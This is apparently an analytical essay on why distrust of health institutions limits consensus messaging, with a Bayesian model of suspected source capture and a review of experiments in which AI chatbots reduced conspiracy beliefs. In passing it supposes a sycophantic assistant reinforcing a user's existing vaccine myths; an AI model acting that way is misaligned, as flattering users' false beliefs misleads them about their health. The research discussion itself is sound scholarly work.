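Some distrust of health institutions is based on what they have done. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with untreated syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Doctors lied to the men, saying they were treating them for "bad blood". They withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s, and let men die. The CDC was in charge of the study by the 1960s, and its officials reviewed it in 1969 and decided to continue. They stopped only after a former employee, Peter Buxtun, took the story to the press. The study is a reason to doubt health officials' honesty and concern for patients, rather than their medical knowledge.

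Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that the revelation of the Tuskegee study had reduced the life expectancy of Black men at age 45 by up to a year and a half, because those who lived nearer to Tuskegee or more closely resembled the study's victims avoided doctors afterwards. But Tuskegee can't fully explain mistrust among Black Americans. When Dwayne Brandon and colleagues surveyed Baltimore residents in 2005, people who knew about the study were no more mistrustful of medical care than those who didn't. Ordinary bad experiences with doctors may matter more. Tuskegee explains even less of the recent decline in trust. Kennedy and Kikuchi found that Black and White Americans now have similar confidence in scientists, and that the earlier gap closed largely because White Republicans lost confidence.

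Commercial influence is a more common complaint, and here too distrustful users have some grounds for it. In 1967 Harvard researchers published a review in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that played down sugar's role in heart disease, without disclosing that the sugar industry had paid them. In 1995 the FDA approved a label for the opioid OxyContin that suggested its slow release made abuse less likely, though the manufacturer had no trials showing this. The official who had overseen the FDA's review later joined the company. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored drug and device studies reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies.

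A general pattern like this can't show that a particular finding is false. The 2019 Danish study of the MMR vaccine received money from the Danish health ministry and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls a large drug company. That company doesn't make MMR vaccines, so the motive for bias is weak. Even so, a parent would feel deceived if an assistant called the study independent and the parent later discovered the connection. An assistant loses little by mentioning it first.

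Sobkowicz describes how competition for grants and publications can also spread poor methods, even when no researcher cheats, and cites a project that replicated only 36 of 97 published psychology findings. A user who brings this up is questioning how reliable scientific results are rather than accusing anyone of lying. For vaccines and autism, the many repeat studies are a fairly strong answer to that doubt.

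The philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues in *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021) that parents hesitate mainly because they have little trust in the institutions that give the advice. She thinks officials misread these parents by assuming that they lack information, reason badly or reject expertise altogether, explanations that all put the fault in the public. Parents often want to know whether a vaccine is safe for their own child, and officials reply with the average risk for a population. If she is right, more facts from the same officials will do little, and the institutions have to earn trust by behaving better.

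Some of the polling supports her. Republicans with a college degree are about as likely as those without one to have a great deal of confidence in scientists (15% and 13%), while among Democrats the difference is large. In a KFF poll of 2,480 adults in May 2026, 46% of people without a doctor or other provider they trusted believed that COVID-19 vaccines had killed more people than the virus, compared with 24% of the rest. The link held after KFF (2026) controlled for education, party, insurance and other factors.

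The same poll also suggests that many people don't know whether common claims about vaccines are true. KFF asked about four false claims, and only about 7% of adults thought all four were definitely or probably true. Another 31% gave a mixture of answers and said "probably" in at least half of them. This uncertain group included 45% of the parents who had skipped or delayed recommended vaccines for their children, and people without a degree were more likely to be in it. Goldenberg's account seems right for the parent who suspects a cover-up, but an uncertain parent may want a clear explanation, and an assistant that assumes they are hostile would misjudge them.

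Sobkowicz emphasises that adversaries look for existing distrust and exploit it by manufacturing further doubt. Real scandals make this easier, which is a reason for an assistant to discuss them accurately rather than leave them to people promoting a theory.

### Who consults assistants, and how far they trust them

ABC News' round-up of polls, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026), reported that 29% of US adults use AI at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. Among people who had used AI for health information, 19% told KFF that the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason, and 18% said the same about not having a regular provider.

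Americans trust their own doctors far more than any other source of health information. In July 2026, KFF found that 86% trusted their doctor or other provider at least a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 51% each for the CDC and FDA and 24% for President Trump. Doctors were the only source that large majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all trusted. *Public Confidence in One's Own Healthcare Provider Remains High* (Rozansky, 2026) reports that in Annenberg's surveys, confidence in people's own providers stayed high while confidence in the federal agencies fell.

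KFF (2026) found that few adults trust AI to provide reliable health information, but most of those who have used it for that purpose do. Good experiences may have won them over, or they may have used it because they already trusted it. Trust in AI doesn't extend to the companies that make it. In a CNN poll cited by ABC News, 69% of Americans trusted AI companies only a little or not at all to do what is best for users. Some people also think that AI assistants lean politically. So when an assistant quotes the CDC to a user who distrusts the agency, that user often distrusts the assistant's maker as well.

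### AI use and belief in vaccine myths

People who often use AI for health information are more likely to believe some vaccine myths. In KFF's May poll, published in June, 35% of people who used AI for health advice at least weekly said it was definitely or probably true that MMR vaccines "have been proven to cause autism". Among people who never used it for health, 20% said the same. KFF found a similar pattern for myths about mRNA vaccines. The gap was wider for social media, with 37% of weekly users compared with 16% of those who never used it for health.

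The gap might only reflect what kind of people use AI. Younger adults, for example, might both use chatbots more and know less about measles. KFF therefore controlled for age, race and ethnicity, education, party and other factors, in effect comparing frequent users with non-users who were similar in these respects. The association was still statistically significant. The 15-point gap is the difference before these controls, and KFF didn't publish the adjusted figure.

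None of the controls KFF names for this comparison measures distrust itself, and distrust could produce both belief in the myth and regular AI use. A parent who thinks doctors are hiding something has a reason to ask a chatbot instead. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of distrustful people and 10% of everyone else believe the myth, whether or not they use AI. If half of weekly users but only a fifth of non-users are distrustful, then 35% of users and 20% of non-users will believe the myth. Those are the percentages KFF found, but in this example chatbots have changed nobody's mind. The two groups would have to differ greatly for distrust to explain the whole gap, so other causes may contribute, such as lacking a trusted doctor or using social media heavily.

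The poll also can't rule out that chatbots influence what users believe. A sycophantic assistant could strengthen a belief a user already held, and one that repeats the CDC's revised page could create a new doubt. KFF interviewed people once, so it can't tell whether they believed the myth before they began asking AI about their health. Researchers could find out by following the same people over time, or by randomly assigning some to discuss vaccines with an assistant and measuring their beliefs before and after.

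Whatever the cause, many people who ask assistants for health advice lean towards believing the myth. About a fifth of US adults use AI for health advice at least weekly, and 35% of them think the link with autism is definitely or probably proven. That is about 7% of all US adults, or nearly 19 million people.

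## Why citing a consensus can lower trust in whoever cites it

When an assistant tells a distrustful parent that health agencies have found no link between vaccines and autism, the parent gets evidence about the assistant as well as about vaccines. An honest assistant could well give this answer, but one built to repeat the official line certainly would. A short calculation shows how a parent who reasons correctly can end up slightly less worried about vaccines and much more suspicious of the assistant.

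### A source that may be captured

Let c be the user's suspicion of capture. A captured source always makes a given claim, while an honest one makes it with probability a when the claim is true and b when it is false. The user therefore expects to hear the claim with probability c + (1 − c)a if it is true and c + (1 − c)b if it is false. Dividing these gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which hearing the claim should multiply the user's odds that it is true:

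[c + (1 − c)a] / [c + (1 − c)b]

This is Goldman's ratio, modified to include the possibility of capture. When c is 1, the ratio is 1, as it was for the guru's disciples.

Suppose the parent thinks there is a 30% chance that vaccines do not cause autism, and that an honest assistant would judge the matter correctly 95% of the time, so a is 0.95 and b is 0.05. If the parent does not suspect capture, the ratio is 19, and the assistant's answer raises the 30% to about 89%. If the parent thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is captured, the ratio is about 1.9, and the same answer raises the 30% to only about 44%.

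The answer also lowers the parent's trust in the assistant. In 2,000 hypothetical cases that match the parent's expectations, the assistant is captured in 1,000 and honest in 1,000. The captured assistant always says that vaccines are not to blame, although this is true in only 300 of its cases. The honest assistant says so in 285 of the 300 cases where it is true and in 35 of the 700 where it is false. The parent therefore hears this answer in 1,320 cases, and in 1,000 of those, or 76%, it comes from a captured assistant. The parent's suspicion of capture rises from 50% to 76%, although the assistant told the truth and the parent made no error.

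| Suspicion of capture before the answer | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the claim afterwards (30% before) | Suspicion of capture afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 89% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 74% | 26% |
| 25% | 3.3 | 59% | 51% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 44% | 76% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 32% | 97% |

Hearing the consensus answer increases any suspicion that the source is captured, because a captured source always gives this answer and an honest one might not have. How much suspicion grows depends on what the user expected an honest source to say. It rises only from 50% to 54% in an equally suspicious parent who is already 90% sure that vaccines do not cause autism. The assistant loses the least trust among people who already agree with it, so a developer who looks at the average user could easily miss the problem.

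The damage spreads to other subjects. Suppose the first parent, who now thinks it 76% likely that the assistant is captured, asks about a different claim that also seems 30% likely. The assistant's endorsement raises that to only about 35%, while raising the suspicion of capture to 91%. Trust can also recover. Suppose an honest assistant would volunteer some true fact that embarrasses the agencies 60% of the time, and a captured one 10% of the time. Hearing that fact would lower the parent's suspicion from 76% to about 34%.

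Belief in the claim never falls in this model, provided an honest source is more likely to assert truths than falsehoods. Even a parent who is 90% sure of capture comes to believe the claim slightly more. The model therefore predicts small gains in belief alongside a loss of trust. It doesn't predict backfire, in which people believe a claim less after hearing it.

### What checkable evidence can add

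Suppose the assistant instead offers checkable evidence that is four times as likely to turn up if vaccines do not cause autism as if they do. A ratio of 4 is much weaker than the 19 that an honest source's word would carry, but the parent doesn't have to discount it for capture. The parent's belief that vaccines do not cause autism rises from 30% to about 63%, compared with 44% for the assistant's word alone. On these numbers, the evidence raises belief more than the assistant's word whenever the parent puts the chance of capture above 20%. Citing a more impressive authority can't make up the difference, because even if an honest source never made mistakes, the ratio would be 1/c, which is only 2 for a parent who puts the chance of capture at 50%.

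The 63% assumes that the parent can fully test the evidence, which is rarely possible. An assistant chooses which studies to mention, and a captured one could nearly always find a study on its side. Suppose the evidence would turn up 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false, and the parent thinks it 50% likely that the assistant searched until it found something suitable. The ratio then drops to (0.5 + 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.1), or 1.5, and belief reaches only 39%, less than it did after the bare statement about health agencies. So citing a study works better than citing an authority only if the user has some reason to think that nobody hand-picked the study, for example because it is the largest of its kind or because the assistant also describes the studies that point the other way. Facts do seem to matter in practice. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026)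 found that conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories shifted beliefs much less when the AI was told to argue without evidence.

Motivated reasoning is a rival explanation for the parent's reaction. On this account, people accept or reject evidence according to whether they like the conclusion, and complain about the source afterwards. The two explanations are hard to separate because people who dislike a conclusion usually also distrust whoever asserts it. Even the CDC's reversal in November 2025 does not clearly separate them. A parent who dismissed the agency for years and then welcomed its new page seems to be choosing sources by their conclusions. But a parent reasoning by the model should also have taken the new page seriously, because an agency captured by drug companies would be unlikely to volunteer doubts about vaccines. Asking whether the parent believes the CDC about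 contaminated lettuce might reveal more, though someone who blames drug companies could reasonably trust the agency on food safety.

### Whether the distrust is rational

Several philosophers have argued that people can reach badly mistaken beliefs by reasoning well about whom to trust. C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) distinguishes people in bubbles, who have never heard the other side, from people in echo chambers, who have learned to discount it. Facts may be enough for someone in a bubble. But trusted figures have warned people in an echo chamber that outsiders will lie, so each contradiction from outside confirms the warning. In the model's terms, the warning raises c before the assistant has spoken. Nguyen's example of someone who escaped an echo chamber is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family. Black began to reconsider after a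 Jewish fellow student extended an invitation to Shabbat dinners, and they became friends well before the arguments about Black's beliefs.

Neil Levy goes further in defending the reasoners. In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), he points out that nobody can check most of what they believe, so it is sensible to look for signs that a speaker is competent and means well, including signs of shared values. He thinks these signs have become unreliable because industry-funded institutes imitate scientific ones, and real scientific institutions sometimes give people cause to doubt them. He would rather clean up this environment than teach individuals to reason better.

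In a 2011 article on how laypeople can assess scientific testimony, Elizabeth Anderson argues that anyone with a secondary education and web access can judge whom to believe on a subject like climate change. They can look up whether a speaker has relevant training, conflicts of interest, or a record of misleading people, whether the speaker answers critics or repeats refuted claims, and whether the experts agree. These checks let a user estimate c instead of assuming it. If they are as easy as Anderson thinks, a parent who never tries them is being careless.

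Her checks also depend on sources. A parent who searches for a vaccine researcher's name may first reach a site that collects accusations against that researcher, and Nguyen's echo chambers have their own lists of who is honest. The checks work best on facts that both sides accept, such as who paid for a study. For vaccines and autism, those facts seem to allow moderate suspicion but not near-certainty. Health officials and companies have deceived people before, so c should not be zero. But to justify setting c at 90%, the parent would have to explain how research groups in seven countries, with different funders, all reached the same false result.

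### A published model of distrust

Psychologists have tested much of this on climate change, where the usual consensus message is that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming. One well-known source for the figure is a literature survey led by John Cook (2013). His team rated the abstracts of 11,944 papers and found that 97.1% of those taking a position agreed that humans are causing global warming. About two-thirds of the abstracts took no position. A distrustful reader who discovers this may feel cheated by the bare number, although a good explanation is that scientists seldom restate what their field regards as settled. When the team asked authors to rate their own full papers, more than half of the papers with seemingly neutral abstracts turned out to endorse the consensus.

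In 2016 Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky fitted a more elaborate version of the capture model to survey data. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked beliefs in which a change in one alters the probabilities of the others. Their network linked support for free markets, trust in climate scientists, belief in human-caused warming, and belief that a scientific consensus exists. Earlier researchers had used a similar network to explain why devout Christians in a 1975 experiment became more certain of their faith after reading a report that undermined it. Believers who already expect false attacks on their religion learn little from encountering one.

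Cook and Lewandowsky estimated how likely people would think a consensus was if they distrusted climate scientists and thought human-caused warming was false. The probability was 0.84 in the United States and 0.48 in Australia. Cook and Lewandowsky interpret the American figure as an expectation that scientists would collude or fall into groupthink, which is close to strongly suspecting capture.

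That figure alone makes a consensus uninformative, but it can't make belief fall. Belief falls in the American model because of a second estimate, that distrustful people would expect a consensus with a probability of just 0.04 if human-caused warming were real. For someone certain that scientists can't be trusted, news of a consensus then counts against warming by nearly 20 to 1. In the Australian model, the estimates were 0.94 if warming were real and 0.48 if it weren't, so the same news counts in favour by about 2 to 1. The American 0.04 is probably shaky, since few people both accept human-caused warming and distrust the scientists who study it. Still, it shows that backfire requires the user to think scientists are more likely to present a united front when they are wrong, as when someone says, "They wouldn't all be insisting on it if they had nothing to hide."

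A 2013 experiment on 325 Americans and 400 Australians showed some of them a short text and graphic about the 97% agreement among climate scientists on human-caused warming. People who had not seen the message estimated, on average, that 57% of climate scientists agreed, compared with 91% among those who had. In Australia, the message narrowed the gap between supporters and opponents of free markets. In the United States, it made strong supporters of free markets less convinced of human-caused warming and less trusting of climate scientists, as a theory of capture with backfire would predict.

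The statistical support for this pattern was weak. The test of whether the message's effect on belief varied by both worldview and country narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and the same test for trust was not close (p = 0.34). The American result also failed to hold up. *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, 2017) reports that Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker tried again with a larger American sample and found that the message partly offset the influence of free-market views.

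People may also doubt settled science without distrusting anyone. *Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) simulated scientists, contrarians and 1,000 members of the public, who all began by giving climate change a probability of 1%. The scientists judged temperature trends over many years, typically 15 or 30, while the contrarians typically looked at only three years and read them with a bias against warming. The scientists still came to agree, though more slowly than without the contrarians. The public listened to both groups, updated rationally on what it heard, and remained ambivalent. A user in that position needs to know how many experts are on each side, which a consensus message provides.

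### The gateway belief model

Van der Linden and his co-authors proposed in 2015 that a belief about consensus acts as a gateway to other beliefs about climate change. In their model, someone who hears the 97% figure raises their estimate of how many scientists agree. That makes them more likely to believe that climate change is happening, that humans cause it and that it is worrying, and these beliefs increase their support for action. In the first test, 1,104 Americans answered questions about climate before and after seeing either one of ten versions of the message or unrelated news stories. People who saw the message raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 12.8 percentage points.

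Dan Kahan, in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* (2017), reanalysed the data and found that the consensus message had no statistically significant effect on belief in climate change or support for action. People who read it differed from a control group, which read about unrelated topics, by 1.3 points on a 100-point scale for belief and 2.5 points for support. The published before-and-after averages for these questions combined the two groups, which hid this. The statistical model linked the message directly only to perceived consensus, so the later links to belief and support were just correlations. Kahan also noted that telling people "97%" and then asking them for the percentage invites them to repeat it, as nearly a third did.

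In their reply, van der Linden and colleagues argued that Kahan should have compared how much each person changed, rather than where the groups ended up. On that measure, the message did affect worry and belief in human causation. They blamed the weaker results on the small control group of 115 people, and reported a new experiment with 6,301. In that experiment, the message had a large effect on perceived consensus (Cohen's d = 0.88, meaning the group averages differed by 0.88 standard deviations). It had much smaller effects on belief that humans cause warming (0.23), belief that warming is happening (0.14) and support for action (0.09). With a d of 0.09, the average person who saw the message supported action more than about 54% of those who did not, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

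The larger experiment answers Kahan's main objection by showing direct effects on belief and support, though he was right that the original data didn't establish them. It is harder to prove that the message changes belief by changing perceived consensus. *The Gateway Belief Model* (2019), the full analysis, again found that changes in perceived consensus predicted changes in belief. But the researchers randomly assigned the message, not the perception of consensus, so participants who wanted to please them might have changed both answers.

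A parent may accept that doctors agree about vaccines but think drug companies have paid them off. For that parent, seeing that doctors agree is no reason to trust vaccines, so a message can greatly increase perceived consensus and still have little effect on what the parent believes about vaccines.

### What happens among people with low trust

The best evidence on trust comes from *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), which randomly assigned 10,527 people to read one of three texts. One was the usual message that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, another added that 88% of climate experts consider climate change a crisis, and the third was a control. The usual message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement (d = 0.47) and slightly strengthened their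 beliefs that climate change is real (0.06) and that humans cause it (0.10). Its effect on support for public action was close to zero (0.02). The longer message was no more effective.

Večkalov and colleagues found that the message led people with low trust in climate scientists to correct their estimates more than people with high trust did, apparently because they had started further from 97%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Conservatives also adjusted their estimates slightly more than others did. These results are evidence against the idea that distrustful people refuse to listen.

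But when the researchers tested whether trust made the message's effect larger or smaller, they looked only at perceptions of what scientists think. They did not test whether low-trust readers also changed their minds about the climate, and they did not measure trust in scientists after the message. A reader who strongly suspects capture could raise their estimate of scientific agreement from 70% to 97%, believe no more in global warming than before, and think worse of climate scientists, and the researchers would record only the first change. The samples were also unusual. The researchers recruited largely through social media, about two-thirds of participants had a university degree, and participants already put scientific agreement at 85% on average before reading anything.

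*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) describes a consensus message that changed people's behavior in the Czech Republic. The researchers first surveyed 9,650 Czech doctors, and about 90% trusted the COVID-19 vaccines and intended to be vaccinated themselves. But in a sample of 2,101 adults, the most common guess was that only half of doctors trusted the vaccines. In March 2021 the researchers showed a random half of this sample charts of the doctors' answers, and then asked everyone in the sample about their vaccinations until November.

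Two weeks later, those who had seen the charts estimated doctors' trust 5 points higher than the others did. By July, when any adult could get a vaccine, they were about 4 points more likely to have had one, and the gap lasted until the end of the study. Because 70% to 75% of the control group were vaccinated by then, this meant 13% to 16% fewer unvaccinated people. Checks against official vaccination certificates found no sign that people had falsely reported being vaccinated. The effect came mainly from people who had not intended to get vaccinated, though Bartoš and colleagues treat this comparison as tentative.

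People who don't plan to be vaccinated may still trust doctors, so this result doesn't show how the distrustful parent would respond. Bartoš and colleagues expect such a message to work better where people trust doctors more, and Czechs' trust in doctors is about average. Doctors are also an unusually good choice of expert, since many people who distrust health agencies still trust their own doctor.

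Another advantage of the charts over an agency's statement was that they showed thousands of doctors' separate answers about whether they planned to get vaccinated themselves. A doctor paid to recommend a dangerous vaccine would have little reason to take it, so these plans are evidence even for someone who suspects bribery. Since only 24% of the doctors contacted replied, someone could still suspect that the survey reached only enthusiasts, or that the doctors lied. But official figures later put vaccination among Czech doctors at 88%.

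### Reactance and backfire

Some people respond to being told about a consensus with what psychologists call reactance, a mixture of anger and counterarguing that attempts at persuasion may provoke. *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) traces a dispute about whether consensus messages have this effect. In 2019 Ma and colleagues reported that the messages provoked reactance in climate sceptics, particularly Republicans and Independents, and that this reactance was associated with less support for climate policy. Van der Linden's team replied that the messages did not cause reactance, though they found that conservatives considered them more manipulative than liberals did. In 2021 Chinn and Hart used both teams' designs and found that people who saw a consensus message reported more reactance than people who saw none, mainly because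 of Republicans. Van der Linden's team answered that the difference between the parties was small.

Even if the messages annoy people, they may not backfire. A message can both annoy and inform a reader, and its overall effect depends on which influence is stronger. Ma and colleagues estimated only the support lost through reactance. Rode and colleagues estimated the overall effect by pooling 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants. The average effect on climate attitudes was a Hedges' g of 0.09 (Hedges' g is Cohen's d corrected for small samples). It was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives, and the gap between liberals and conservatives could easily be due to chance.

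Backfire is therefore rare. Kahan cites a 2017 experiment in which Bolsen and Druckman found it among politically sophisticated Republicans, and Rode and colleagues' estimates are consistent with occasional results like that. They predict that the true effect among conservatives in a new study would fall between −0.06 and 0.19, and even the lower end would be a tiny loss. Their analysis covers only 20 experiments, too few to detect modest differences between groups, and all date from 2019 or earlier, before the pandemic changed how Republicans see scientists. Worldwide results published later by Večkalov and colleagues also show no backfire among conservatives or people with low trust.

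A more alarming recent result doesn't change this. *When Truth Misleads* (Müller and Holzinger, 2026) reports that traditional fact-checks pushed beliefs away from the truth 39% of the time. But the study had only 45 participants, divided among three treatments and three levels of trust in institutions, or about five people per combination. The fact-checks also did worst with the people who trusted institutions most, the opposite of what a theory based on distrust would predict.

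Suspicion of capture can't be the main reason for the small effects in these experiments, either. Liberals trust climate scientists more than conservatives do, yet the message barely changed their views. Many already believed in climate change, and one short text seldom changes anyone's mind about a familiar subject. Rode and colleagues found that other kinds of message about climate change were about as effective.

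The absence of backfire fits the capture model, in which hearing a claim never lowers belief in it. The experiments provide much less evidence about the model's other prediction, that trust in the source falls. Rode and colleagues mostly pooled measures of climate beliefs, worry and policy support, which would not reveal a loss of trust. Conservatives were more likely to call the messages manipulative, which hints at such a loss, but they may have been suspicious before reading them. A reader who moved slightly towards the consensus would count as a small success in these data, even if they concluded that the sender was manipulating them and would never consult it again.

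## What AI dialogues do to conspiracy beliefs

Short consensus messages barely change people's beliefs, but conversations with an AI have changed them much more. In the best-known experiments, people who believed a conspiracy theory argued about it with an AI for about eight minutes and became roughly 20% less confident in it. These believers resemble the distrustful parent more than the readers of a climate message do, because a conspiracy theory usually implies that official sources are lying or have been fooled.

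### The 2024 experiments

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), reports two experiments with paid American volunteers from an online research panel. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone whose answer was not a conspiracy theory or who rated it below 50.

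They then randomly assigned 60% of these believers to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, and 40% to discuss something unrelated, such as whether cats are better than dogs. For the first group, the model received the participant's theory, reasons and rating, and an instruction to "very effectively persuade" the person out of the belief. After three rounds of messages, the participant rated the same sentence again. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

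A parent in this experiment might have written that drug companies pay agencies to hide a link between vaccines and autism, and that a cousin's child stopped talking a week after a vaccination. The model could then have answered that story, for example by explaining that signs of autism often appear at the age when children receive the MMR vaccine. Earlier debunking attempts usually gave everyone the same text, which may never have addressed a particular person's reason for believing the theory.

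In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than among those who discussed something else (d = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). Consensus messages had an average effect on climate attitudes of only about 0.09, but this comparison somewhat overstates the conversations' advantage. Everyone in the experiments began in the upper half of the scale, so their ratings varied little, which makes d larger for the same difference in points.

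In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the others. The researchers contacted the same people 10 days and two months later and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. About a third had dropped out by then, at similar rates in both groups. Belief in theories about COVID-19 also fell, by about 12 points. Belief fell by about 6 points even among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview.

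Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, such as a need for certainty or control, and that facts therefore have little effect on believers. Costello's explanation, quoted in MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), was that much of the time "people just didn't have the right information". The experiments favour his view over the strongest versions of the earlier one, though a belief can meet a need and still respond to evidence.

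Two checks suggest that the model mostly persuaded people with true statements. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims and judged 127 true and one misleading. Also, 1.2% of participants had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments, and their belief did not fall. That second result comes from only about 25 people, but it is relevant to suspicion of capture, because people would be right to suspect a source that talked them out of true accusations as easily as false ones.

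### What the authors corrected

*Science*, which published the article, later issued an expression of concern about it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the authors had found two problems. The screening rules in the analysis code differed from those described in the article, and an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. The sample sizes in the authors' version of the article were already hard to reconcile, with 2,190 believers in the abstract but samples of 774 and 1,553, a total of 2,327, in the methods section.

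On 29 September 2026 the authors added corrected data to the public archive Dryad. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* gives corrected samples of 748 and 1,346 people. Its abstract now puts the number of believers who rated their theory both before and after the conversation at 2,044, and still reports a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. The article had also said that its main calculations used robust standard errors, which allow for uneven variation between people, but the original code used ordinary ones, as does the corrected analysis. The more detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may have changed slightly.

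The main result also has independent support. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced it in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

### Which parts of the conversation matter

The facts, patient tone, long answers, and seemingly neutral speaker in the 2024 conversations might all have helped persuade people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tried to separate these effects with two further experiments on 2,193 Americans who believed conspiracy theories. They changed one feature of the conversation at a time in the first experiment and tested whether a conversation was necessary in the second.

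| Experiment | What the researchers did | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First (1,290 people, GPT-4) | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| First | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| First | Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| First | Told the AI to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
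| First | Left participants' own evidence out of the sentence they rated | 13.3 |
| First | Asked for the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| First | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
| Second (903 people, GPT-5.2) | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| Second | Sent one tailored message | 11.8 |
| Second | Held a conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

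Only the instruction to avoid evidence clearly weakened the effect. An AI with this instruction still told people that their theory was false, but it made less than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. It used analogies, stories and sympathy instead. In most of these conversations, it asked people to think about those hurt by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

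This matters for the parent because the AI in this condition behaved much like an assistant that gives a verdict and some kindness but no studies. It isn't a direct test of telling people that "health agencies agree", since the AI almost never mentioned experts either. The instruction removed facts, citations and reasoning together, so the experiment can't show which omission had the most effect.

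The AI's warmth made no detectable difference to how far belief fell. When told only to inform, the AI gave about as much evidence as usual and reduced belief just as much, though it scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on a measure of rapport-building. The brief version, which cut half the words and most of the social material, did no worse than the standard one at reducing belief.

People who knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds still lost 9.1 points of belief, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to be fair as well as persuasive. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the effect of the standard conversation. Disclosure could plausibly weaken the effect by as much as about 6 points or strengthen it by as much as about 2.5. It could therefore reduce the effect by a third, and an experiment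 of this size would probably not detect the change. The same caution applies to the results on debate framing and rapport.

A single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This comparison was more precise, but it could still reliably detect only losses of about a third or more. The result is relevant to assistants because many users ask one question and read one answer. In the experiment, though, participants had already written down what they believed and why. An assistant that receives only the question "Do vaccines cause autism?" lacks this information and would have to ask for it or guess.

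Even the successful conversations left most people believing the conspiracy. In the first experiment's standard version, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6, and about one in six of those who had started above the midpoint ended below it. If those averages were one person's probabilities, the conversation would have divided the odds in favour of the conspiracy by about 1.8, compared with about 1.3 for the version without evidence. Under the capture model, checkable evidence could reduce the odds by much more, but few participants can have checked anything during the conversation, so they were still partly taking the AI's word for it.

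### Whether citing experts puts people off

Costello and colleagues found that conspiracy beliefs fell more when the AI's first message relied more on sources and experts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if distrustful people treated every appeal to authority as propaganda. The researchers had another model rate each first message for 16 persuasive strategies, which they grouped into five families. Each standard deviation increase in the use of facts and reasoned rebuttal was associated with a further 4.9-point fall in belief. For sources and experts, the further fall was 3.2 points, even after adjusting for the other strategies. Rapport, stories, and appeals to empathy or harm had no clear association with belief change in this analysis.

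This is evidence against the simple claim that appeals to authority repel people who believe in conspiracies, but it is weaker than the comparisons in the table because nobody randomly assigned the AI to cite experts. The AI may have cited them more often when a theory was easier to refute, and it chose which experts to cite.

The kind of authority may matter too. In one conversation, the AI cited the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for a steel temperature of up to 1,000°C. A reader can look that number up and compare it with what engineers elsewhere say. "Health agencies agree" gives the parent nothing similar to look up. The researchers grouped mentions of expert consensus with credible sources and suggestions for further reading, so their category doesn't distinguish between citing experts in place of evidence and citing them to help the reader find it.

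The association is also compatible with the capture model, since the analysis looked only at belief and not at trust in the speaker.

### People who distrust AI, and people who distrust institutions

Before describing their theory, participants in several of these experiments rated how far they agreed with the statement "I generally trust new AI technologies like ChatGPT". Costello and colleagues pooled the second experiment from *Just the Facts* with both of the 2024 experiments, for a total of 2,594 people. The dialogue's effect on belief grew by about 2.1 points for each step up the seven-point trust scale. But among people one standard deviation below the average in trust, belief still fell 10.7 points more than it did among similar people in the control groups.

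So evidence from an AI can work even on users who don't trust AI much. The parent, however, is mainly suspicious of drug companies and health agencies. Someone may deeply distrust the CDC but like ChatGPT. The pooled analysis can't show how such a person would respond, because it sorted people only by their trust in AI.

In the second 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations worked better on people who trusted institutions more. But they measured that trust after the conversation, so the pattern may have arisen because people who had just changed their minds about a government plot then reported more trust in institutions. A better test would measure trust in the relevant institutions before the conversation and then see whose beliefs change.

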